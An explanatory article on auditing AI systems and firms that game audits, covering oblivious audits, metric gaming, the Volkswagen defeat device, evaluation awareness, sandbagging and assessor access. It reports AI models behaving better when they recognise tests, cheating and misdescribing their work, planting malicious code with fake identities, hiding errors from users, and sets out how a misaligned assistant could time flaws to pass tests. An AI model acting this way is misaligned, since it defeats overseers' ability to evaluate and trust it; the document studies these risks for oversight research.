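2. The firm runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers. The digest reveals none of the answers but would expose any later change to them.
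3. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the fetched answers and decides whether the firm passes.

For each lookup in the third step, the auditor sends an encrypted list that has a one at the position it wants to read and zeros everywhere else. The firm combines this list with its table of answers and returns the result, which only the auditor can decrypt. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so the firm reveals no extra secrets.

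Without such protection, a firm whose gap is one point over the limit can pass an audit of 400 known cases, half from each group, by changing only two answers. To catch this, the auditor adds a few canaries, which are cases whose correct answers it already knows, perhaps from putting the same questions to the firm's public service as an ordinary customer. Like the backchecks in Gujarat, canaries let the auditor compare what the firm reported with an independent measurement.

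The chance that a canary exposes the firm depends on the share of answers that the firm has changed. Hiding 1,000 questions among 2,000 doubles the number of changes needed but does not change that share. The share rises only because the firm cannot know which answers the auditor will draw, so it has to narrow the gap by more than the limit requires to be reasonably sure of passing.

Godinot and colleagues estimated the benefit on several public datasets. In one, to hide half of a 16-point racial gap in predictions about defendants, a firm had to change 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit, but 156 of 2,778 in the oblivious one. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%, and with five, from 11% to 21%.

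These figures probably overstate the benefit. The theorem behind them gives enough changes for a chosen probability of passing, which may be far more than the firm needs. Here, even 156 is the number of changes that would remove the gap completely. By the usual normal approximation, about 94 changes would give the firm an 80% chance of passing, and 50 canaries would then expose the firm about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than in an ordinary audit.

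Detection is also less likely when a group is small, because changing a few answers shifts that group's rate substantially. In a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, the chance of detection with 50 canaries was 1.5% in the ordinary audit and 2.8% in the oblivious one.

The procedure requires little computation. After some preparation, a lookup takes about a millisecond in a small table of answers and 3.6 seconds in one of eight gigabytes. The firm's main task is to run its model on the larger set of cases. The auditor, however, needs the power to impose the procedure, a candidate set that resembles real use, and canaries that the firm cannot recognise. The digest fixes the answers that the firm gave for the audit but doesn't oblige it to deploy the model that produced them, so the firm could still substitute another model.

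### Scoring equivalent versions together

Honest answers to secret questions are of little use if the score measures the wrong thing. This happened with the platform that met its limit by recommending reworded harmful posts. Burnat and Davidson prove in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* that a platform can do this whenever the scoring program scores two equivalent versions of a harmful item differently.

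The proposed repair groups equivalent versions and gives each one the highest score in its group. "I hate women" and "I despise women" would get the same score, even if the program had rated one of them far lower. The platform then gains nothing by swapping one version for another. Among all rules that treat equivalent versions alike and never lower a score, this one raises scores the least.

The repaired score also guarantees a maximum share of harmful recommendations. In the paper's catalogue, every harmful recommendation scores at least 0.85 after the repair, so with the limit of 0.20 on the average score, harmful items can make up at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, of recommendations. A simulated platform that maximised engagement under the 0.20 limit recommended only harmful content before the repair and 7.4% harmful content after it. Using each group's average score instead of its highest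 would also stop the swapping, but the guaranteed maximum would rise to 42%.

The guarantee fails if there is a kind of harm that the program doesn't recognise in any version. If the highest score in one harmful group were 0.05, the ceiling would be 0.20/0.05, or 400%, which rules nothing out. Burnat and Davidson advise auditors to report such groups separately as uncertified. Mislabelled items pose a similar danger, since a platform could fill its recommendations with the one harmful post that the auditor had marked as safe. The auditor therefore needs to check every version in each harmful group, even if average agreement among the people who label the posts is high.

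### Preparing only for what the test covers

A developer can do well on a test without cheating, by training its system for the tested tasks and neglecting the rest. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model an evaluator who wants a system to be good at everything that matters to society but has tests for only some of it. They prove that a fixed, published set of tests cannot guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out anything that matters. Keeping the individual questions secret does not help, because the developer still knows which skills are untested.

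Their solution is to choose the tasks at random and keep the choice secret. The developer then trains for whatever it believes the evaluator might test, which may include tasks the evaluator cannot test. Suppose an evaluator can test four kinds of dangerous behaviour and a developer knows of eight. The developer works on four if the evaluator publishes its list, but may work on all eight if the list stays secret, because it cannot be sure which ones the evaluator has missed.

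How well this works depends on what the developer believes about the test. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most proportional to the distance between what the developer expects to be tested and what matters. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator knows little will prepare for only a few things.

Secrecy also weakens over time, since every round of testing reveals some of the tasks. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, the proven upper bound on the loss grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *F*), where *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *F* is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, the bound reaches 9% of its maximum after ten rounds and 50% after 100. With 32 revealed per round, it reaches 44% after ten. Testing fewer tasks per round reveals them more slowly but makes scores noisier.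 Testing a quarter as many roughly doubles the typical error.

The lasting remedy is to keep adding tasks where coverage is thin, guided by complaints and reports of failures in use. Truong and colleagues simulated this using eight skills extracted from 48 AI models' results on MMLU-Pro, a standard benchmark. The evaluator's tests covered four of the skills. The loss grew throughout the simulation when no tasks were added, but rose and then fell when they were. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated them, which they say is how many benchmarks operate. Although the benchmark results were real, the developers were simulated and responded as the theory assumes.

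### Gaming the timetable

Regulators increasingly ask for evidence throughout a product's life. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release, and its Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms. A firm that reports repeatedly has new choices, such as when to be honest.

Burnat and Davidson's benchmark of continuous monitoring, which simulated the firm that reported the highest of five estimates, tests five such strategies over 12 reporting rounds. In an audited round, the auditor knows the true figure and flags any report that differs from it by more than the 95% margin of error for the firm's sample. The table shows the average number of rounds, over 30 runs, before an auditor who checked every third round flagged the firm.

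| The firm's strategy | Rounds before detection |
|---|---|
| Adds 0.05 to the true figure every time | 2.0 |
| Reports the highest of five estimates | 2.7 |
| Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Adds 0.05 and cuts its sample from 1,000 to 100 | Never |
| Adds 0.05 only in rounds without an audit | Never |

Cutting the sample helps the firm hide an exaggeration because it widens the margin of error. When the true figure is near one half, the margin is about 0.03 with 1,000 cases and 0.10 with 100, so an exaggeration of 0.05 falls within the margin for the smaller sample. More frequent audits do not help. A rule that flags any sample below 500 cases caught this firm at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest firm that had few cases to report.

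A firm that was honest only when audited defeated all five audit policies in the benchmark, including one that picked rounds at random but announced them in advance. The firm also defeated a policy of auditing every round after a suspicious result, because it never produced one. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random schedule secret, the firm had to either exaggerate all the time or guess which rounds were safe. The auditor caught it in every run, after an average of 1.3 rounds when it always exaggerated and 2.1 when it guessed.

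As with any repeated test, a stricter threshold makes false alarms less likely but delays detection. If the auditor adjusts the threshold for the number of checks it makes, an honest firm has at most a 6.5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, but the firm that reports the highest of five estimates lasts 4.2 rounds before being caught, instead of 2.7.

All the data in the benchmark are synthetic, and the firms follow fixed scripts with no profits or penalties. The benchmark can show that a strategy defeats a particular policy, but it does not measure how often real firms try that strategy. A real auditor also rarely knows the true figure exactly, which would make every strategy harder to detect.

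### When privacy blurs the audit

Some audits use sensitive personal records, which a regulator may want to protect with differential privacy. This method adds random noise to each published statistic, so that changing one person's record barely alters the probability of any result. Less noise means less privacy, and the auditor has a fixed privacy budget to divide among the statistics. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines how a developer reacts when it knows which harms the audit will measure well.

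In their model, the developer spends effort to reduce each harm, but only so far as the audit makes this worthwhile. The visibility of a harm, *η*, combines the precision of its statistic with the share of the auditor's follow-up work devoted to it. In their worked example, an effort of *m* costs *m*²/2 and reduces a harm from 1 to *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>. The developer stops when further effort costs as much as it saves, which happens when

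*ηe*<sup>−*m*</sup> = *m*.

There are three harms, and the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. If the auditor treats them equally, the developer reduces each to 0.84. If the auditor devotes 60% of its follow-up work and 80% of the privacy budget to the first harm, the developer reduces that harm to 0.69 but leaves the other two at 0.95.

Total harm falls by about 5% when harms are weighted by importance, but rises slightly without the weights. The paper's own measure of success, on which lower is better, falls by 17% because it also counts how closely the auditor watches the important harm. So whether the developer's reaction is good or bad for society depends on whether the auditor watches the harms that matter most.

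Burnat and Davidson prove that, in one simple case, a developer that reacts by shifting effort towards the more visible of two harms makes matters worse, by their measure, than if it had split its effort evenly. In this case the two harms start out equal, neglecting the less visible one matters at least as much, and the developer has a fixed amount of effort to divide. The shift does more damage because each further unit of effort on the visible harm achieves less.

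They also wrote an algorithm that accounts for the developer's reaction when choosing the auditor's priorities. In simulations, except under the tightest privacy budget, it improved their measure by 5–14% over equal treatment when all harms mattered equally, and by 20–44% when some mattered more than others. Favouring the more important harms produced part of the second gain, but the algorithm still did 13–20% better. Nobody has tested whether real developers respond this way to announced priorities, and the paper gives no example of an AI audit that uses differential privacy. But the same incentive would arise in any audit with limited resources and published priorities.

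### Bargaining over the rules

All these designs take the rules of the audit as given. Burnat and Davidson exclude bargaining between regulator and platform from their analysis of metrics, but a firm that cannot game a procedure has good reason to lobby over it. Their repair shows that such lobbying could be over technical details. If a platform persuades the regulator to demand stronger proof that two posts are equivalent, some groups of posts will split, and the score of a reworded post that has left its group can fall from 0.85 back to 0.10.

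The oblivious audit gives the firm a similar opportunity, because the firm and the auditor negotiate the candidate set and either can ask for deletions. The firm could reasonably argue that the auditor should use a representative sample. In the example of the 2,000 applicants, an audit of 500 cases would then let the firm widen the gap by up to 61 points instead of 40.

The procedures also differ in how much the auditor must keep secret. A platform has to know which versions count as equivalent before anyone can hold it to the rule, whereas private priors, random tests and surprise schedules work only while they stay secret. Secrecy requires more trust in the auditor because it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions were relevant or hard enough. It also offers little protection if the auditor's staff move to the firm and take the questions with them.

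None of the researchers tested their procedure on a company that was trying to cheat. The Meta case is evidence that firms exploit predictable audits, but it doesn't show that any of the remedies would have worked. The researchers also assumed that the firm would do the deceiving, by changing an answer or swapping a model. If a model itself recognises test questions and behaves better on them, hiding the real questions among 2,000 others will not help, because the model can treat them all as a test.

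## What if the product behaves differently when it is tested?

Some products behave well only while they are being tested. Volkswagen sold such diesel cars in the United States from 2008, perhaps 482,000 of them according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the tests. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

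### How the cars recognised the laboratory

In an emissions laboratory, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published sequence of speeds, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect the test. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* states that every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate that it meets the emission standards. A car with this software was about as likely to pass as a clean one, so a pass had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was almost no evidence that a car was clean.

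Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them in ordinary traffic. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both stayed within it in the Californian regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road, so it was possible to meet it there. The researchers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults until September 2015, when it admitted to using the software, and it later paid heavy fines.

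Since 2017, new car models in the European Union have also had to pass a test on public roads. The drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes and covers town, country and motorway. At first a diesel car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, and regulators later cut this to 1.43 times and then 1.1. Software that detects the laboratory test is of little use when the car must also meet a limit on the road. But the road test still has set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can design for those ranges and neglect emissions outside them.

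A car can be tuned to run cleanly under the conditions of an emissions test without detecting that it is being tested. An auditor could distinguish tuning from detection by turning the steering wheel while the car follows the usual cycle on the rollers. If emissions jump, the software is reacting to signs of a test. A car that is only tuned would stay clean, because its speed and engine load have not changed, and would pollute more only when driven harder than the cycle requires. Testing under more varied conditions reduces the benefit of tuning, but a product that can still tell those tests from ordinary use can continue to behave differently during them.

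Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to recognise tests, but a product can come to do so without anybody intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to prevent fast copying and checked for it only during certain episodes. The programs evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. This took no reasoning by the programs, since the checks removed every one that copied fast during the checked episodes.

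### How often AI systems recognise a test

Advanced AI systems often write out their reasoning as they work, and sometimes they remark that a task looks like a test. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI explains that more capable models are better at spotting made-up data, inconsistent responses from software tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Newer models may therefore recognise a test that looked real to earlier ones.

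The highest recent figure is 96%, reported by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This is the share of cases in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a system behaves as its developers intend. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured models' recognition of testing during real work as well as during tests. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour on a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the study's detailed figures.

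Anthropic's investigators examine a model's internal activity as well as what it writes. Another AI model then judges whether recognising a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that this influence was found in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

| Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
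|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 before release, UK AISI's tests | Considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Six OpenAI models, safety test | Writes that it is being tested | 57–84% |
| The same six models, real work | Writes that it is being tested | 5–24% |
| Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audit | Recognition appears to influence a choice | 43% |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. A rate from tests alone also can't show how well a model distinguishes tests from real work, because a model that treated every task as a test would score 100%. The OpenAI figures are more useful because they cover both tests and real tasks. Suppose a model mentions a test in 70% of tests and 14% of real tasks, near the middle of both ranges, and 100 of its 1,000 tasks are tests. It would mention a test correctly 70 times and wrongly 126 times.

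### When recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway. To show that recognising the test changes the model's behaviour, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only the signs of a test, as an auditor would by turning the steering wheel of a car being tested on rollers.

In an experiment of this kind, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results. Telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference, and the direction depended on whether the description was correct. The test measured whether models respected warnings. Without any hint, models succeeded in 61% of the attempts in which they guessed this correctly. They succeeded in 23% of the attempts in which they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their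 working material, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for a planted one.

All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This is the opposite of the Volkswagen case, and a regulator who relied on the scores would have thought the models less safe than they were. The tests only approximately matched real situations, and six models are a small sample. But OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help a buyer choose between models even though each score was too low.

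*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluator Apollo Research, describes other experiments that found the more familiar pattern. Suppressing a model's recognition that it was being tested led to more covert harmful behaviour, and adding that recognition led to less.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice tried a simpler version on Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available model built on the same system as Mythos 5.2. The task offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

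Peralice calls the result tentative, and some of the fall may have an innocent explanation. The added line mentions behaviour, so it also implies that cheating is unwelcome, and OpenAI's models changed most when they learned what a test was for. Either way, a 7% cheating rate in a recognisable test would be a poor estimate of how often the model would cheat for customers whose instructions contain no such line.

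Anthropic's 43% figure is harder to interpret. It counts cases in which recognising a test seems to have influenced the model's choice, but it does not come from varying the signs of a test, so it does not show what the model would have done otherwise. Cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its models recognise tests without estimating how much their behaviour changes, or in which direction. A decision maker needs both estimates to correct the test result.

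### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can also wrongly conclude that a real situation is a test. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one, it tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and used fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer. EWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that a human rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm.

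Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

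Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says that nothing is real. Otherwise, a developer would have an excuse for every failed test. The OpenAI study also gives some reason for caution about reading too much into a failure, since its models failed partly because they misread what the test was about. An evaluator can separate the two explanations by asking whether the same mistake could happen in real use, as Mythos 5's already had.

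According to eWeek, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether such improvements come from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested. Rerunning the same simulation cannot settle this, because the score would improve under either explanation.

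### A game between the tester and the system

Kovařík and colleagues worked out how informative a good test result is if the system under test behaves strategically. In their example, a company has built an AI coding assistant and will release it only if 1,000 tests turn up no security flaw. Customers will then use it 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it favours planting flaws once it is in use. The argument requires only that the assistant act as if it were pursuing a goal, not that it be conscious or have real desires.

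If a misaligned assistant planted flaws in 1% of tasks, whether or not it was being tested, its chance of getting through 1,000 tests without planting one would be 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. A pass would then be almost proof of safety.

A strategic assistant would choose the share of tasks in which it plants a flaw, *p*. Suppose it cannot tell tests from real use, gains one unit from each flaw in real use, and gains nothing from writing secure code or from staying unreleased. It does best by maximising

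(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> × 10,000*p*,

which is its chance of passing multiplied by the number of flaws it can expect to plant afterwards. The best choice is 1/1001, or about one task in 1,000. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and plants about ten flaws if it does.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that sometimes sees an unmistakable sign of a test or of real use. The table applies their model to several cases. In the third row, the assistant recognizes 96% of tests with certainty but is never certain that it is in real use. In the fourth, it recognizes 1% of real uses with certainty but is never certain that it is being tested.

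| What a misaligned assistant does | Chance of passing | Flaws in 10,000 uses after a pass | Risk of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants flaws at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Plans, but recognises nothing | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Plans, and recognises 96% of tests | 37% | 250 | 27% |
| Plans, and recognises 1% of real uses | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| Plans, and recognises everything | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

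An assistant that recognises most tests can still be caught by the ones it doesn't recognise. In the third row, only 40 of the 1,000 tests have any effect, so the assistant can have 25 times as many flaws as in the second row and still pass. Running more tests would reduce the number of flaws it could have.

The assistant in the fourth row writes secure code unless it is certain that the task is real, so it passes every test, however many there are, and then plants 100 flaws. In this version of the model, waiting for certainty is the best strategy once more than about one in 1,000 real uses can be recognized with certainty, and adding tests lowers that threshold. How often a system can be sure that it is *not* in a test may therefore matter more than how often it suspects one. UK AISI's 96% does not measure how often a system is sure that a task is real, and a system can consider the possibility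 of a test without being certain of it.

When a misaligned assistant cannot tell tests from real use, extra tests make it more cautious but no easier to catch. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, it plants about one flaw after passing instead of ten, but its chance of passing is still 37%. If it also benefits from being in use, gaining even a hundredth as much from secure code as from a flaw, it does best never to plant one. It then passes every time. The company learns nothing about its aims from the pass, but can rely on its conduct for as long as the assistant cannot tell tests from real use.

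A good result can support a claim about deployment if the system cannot plan to behave differently when tested, though a company would need separate evidence of that. Even if a system recognises every test, succeeding at a task proves that it can do the task, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because it may have held back.

All of this assumes that the company notices every flaw. If the assistant can do some kind of harm that looks like good work or an honest mistake, it can do so both in tests and in use. Something similar happened with Fable 5.2. The automatic grader marked several of the model's attempts as cheating, and Peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, but then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking their figures literally, and the 50% starting risk is only an illustration.

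### Holding back on purpose

Some tests measure whether a system can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. A system can appear safer than it is by deliberately scoring low, which is called sandbagging. Kovařík and colleagues describe an early example from Claude 3.7. The model read that a high score on a biology test would prevent its release, and planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of ethics and gave the correct answers.

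CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, by the end of 2025, UK AISI had found that models could sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. More recent reports are less reassuring. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites results in which models performed worse on tests that appeared to be about safety than on tests that appeared to be about ability.

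In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), UK AISI examined ten ways to detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which ones.

- Methods that relied on black-box access failed to separate the sandbagging models from ordinary ones.
- Simple statistical detectors that read a model's internal activity showed more promise, but the first team's training could mislead them.
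- Changing the instructions to draw out better performance worked only some of the time.
- Extra training on the test's own tasks recovered full performance from the sandbagging models every time, and needed only one correct demonstration.

The extra training also raised the scores of some models that had not been holding back, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and training raises the scores of all 100 and of a fifth of the other 900. Then 280 models improve, and 180 of them, or 64%, were not sandbagging.

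These false alarms matter if a regulator wants to accuse a developer or withdraw a model, but much less if it only wants to know how dangerous the model could be, because the score after training is the better guide to that, whatever made it rise. The paper therefore recommends that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, and leaves reliable detection to further research.

The study's sandbagging models had also been deliberately trained to underperform. A model that learned to hold back during ordinary training might respond differently. The method also requires a correct demonstration of the task, which may not exist if no expert has managed it, and permission to train the model, which few outside assessors have.

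### How much weight a developer's assessment can bear

Developers use the results of alignment tests to argue that a model is safe to release. When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this argument is weakened most if the results are good. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developer's work. One of the report's central claims was that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals. According to the online article *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR rated its agreement with that claim as "Uncertain". Its main concern was that staged tests that tempt a model to misbehave are less informative when the model can tell they are staged.

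UK AISI also asked readers to interpret its sabotage test results cautiously, because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only some kinds of bad behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. In a later round, UK AISI gave models work in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

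Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. In its 2026 risk report, it concedes that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also acknowledged that Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicion of being tested made its behaviour in real use harder to predict, but still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the other evidence Anthropic draws on, including monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and research on the model's internal workings.

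Several kinds of evidence are better than one only if they don't share the same weakness. Outside tests share it when the model recognises that they are tests too. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a system could also adapt to inspections of its internal workings, though they think this would be harder. Transcripts of real use are the most independent evidence on the list, as long as the model didn't mistake the real work for a test.

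### Realistic tests, real use and extra training

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic, which has had some success. UK AISI found that a more realistic setup substantially reduced how often models considered that they were being tested. In OpenAI's method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the new model takes over a real conversation between a user and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. This works less well when the task involves using software, because another AI model must simulate the software's responses, and inconsistencies in them can reveal that it is a test. Better AI should help researchers build more convincing tests, but it will also be better at recognizing them, and nobody knows which will improve faster.

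Evidence from real use avoids the problem of imitation, much as Europe's road test does. It can also reveal failures nobody thought to test for. OpenAI found one when an internal agent disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. But ordinary use is a slow way to find rare failures. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses needs about 30,000 uses without one, and a monitor that would have caught any that occurred. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. Evidence from real use also arrives after people have begun to rely on the product, so it suits a gradual release better than a single decision to approve.

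Extra training is the strongest of the three methods for testing dangerous abilities, because a model that does a task after one demonstration has shown that it can do it. It helps little with testing conduct, because training a model to behave well changes the behaviour that the auditor wanted to measure.

Brazilek and Ornament propose the reverse, making real use look more like a test. This follows the logic of the fourth row of the table, where the assistant did harm only when it was certain that a task was real. They offer the idea for discussion and have not tested it. It would restrain a system that behaves well whenever it might be observed. But Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated, and a system like that could become more dangerous if real work looked more artificial.

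## How much must outside assessors be allowed to see and say?

An outside assessor can give a model extra training or study its behaviour at work only if the developer allows it, and learns less without that access. Developers may also limit what the assessor publishes. The decision maker then learns less than the assessor did, and may not know that anything is missing.

### What each kind of access can rule out

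An assessor with black-box access can prove that a system fails, because one harmful answer is enough. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, since the assessor has tried only some inputs and the system may have recognised them as tests. Some developers also share the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This can reveal a plan that the answer does not show, but the written reasoning may not include everything that influenced the model.

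Assessors with white-box access can also examine a model's internal activity. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that this helps explain why a model behaves as it does. One technique, steering, can show whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test. The assessor finds the internal activity that seems to represent being tested, suppresses it and runs the same test again. If the model now behaves worse, the first result overstated how well it behaves. If nothing changes, recognition probably made no difference, provided the assessor suppressed the right activity. Apollo Research considers white-box access necessary because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

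Training records can show whether a developer trained a model for a test. They include the data the model learned from, the rewards it received and the checkpoints, or versions saved during training. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group. A model may do well on a test of whether it resists being switched off, but only the training records can show whether it was trained to pass that test. If it was, the score is poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

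Records can also reveal behaviour that a test of the finished model would miss. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, while training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI discovered that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An assessor with the checkpoints could find out when this started and what the model was being rewarded for at the time.

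Staff interviews can uncover problems that nobody wrote down and tell an assessor which records to ask for. How much the interviews can rule out depends on who chooses the staff. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem, and that if it does, ten of its 200 researchers know about it and would mention it if asked. An assessor who interviews 20 researchers at random has a 66% chance of reaching at least one who knows. If nobody mentions a problem, the risk falls from 10% to 3.6%. If the company picks the 20 and avoids anyone who knows, the risk stays at 10%, and more interviews chosen the same way would not lower it.

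Employees' opinions are less useful than their knowledge of particular events. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which was studying how much AI had sped up the company's research, treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff had answered with little thought, and faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

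Assessors also need time to use their access. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI, and six in total. Mother Jones reported that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Such an investigation can establish that something happened, but it provides only weak evidence that nothing else did.

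### Four levels of assurance

The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues use to grade audits run from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. This was the best current practice in January 2026, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The proposal makes this the near-term goal for the leading developers.
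- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines a wider range of systems and internal processes.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company on any matter large enough to affect the conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and trial audits to make them practical and affordable. The difficulty is clearest at AAL-4, where the auditor must rule out deception. An auditor can check that a training log is accurate by repeating part of the training, but must also establish that there was no second log, undeclared training run or different model in use.

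To check whether a developer has declared all its computing, an auditor needs evidence the developer does not control. Suppose an auditor could measure how much computing a developer's chips had done in a year, and the declared training runs and customer services accounted for only 70% of it. The developer would have to explain the other 30%. Without an independent measurement, the auditor could only compare the developer's list with a total the developer had also supplied.

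The higher levels would also be hard to maintain, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their products. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit reports to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. That takes continuous monitoring, which gives outsiders a lasting presence inside the company and more chances to leak its secrets.

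### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a company with access to non-public material. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but for most of that time the testers worked from outside the company. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI and test how well it monitored its own AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

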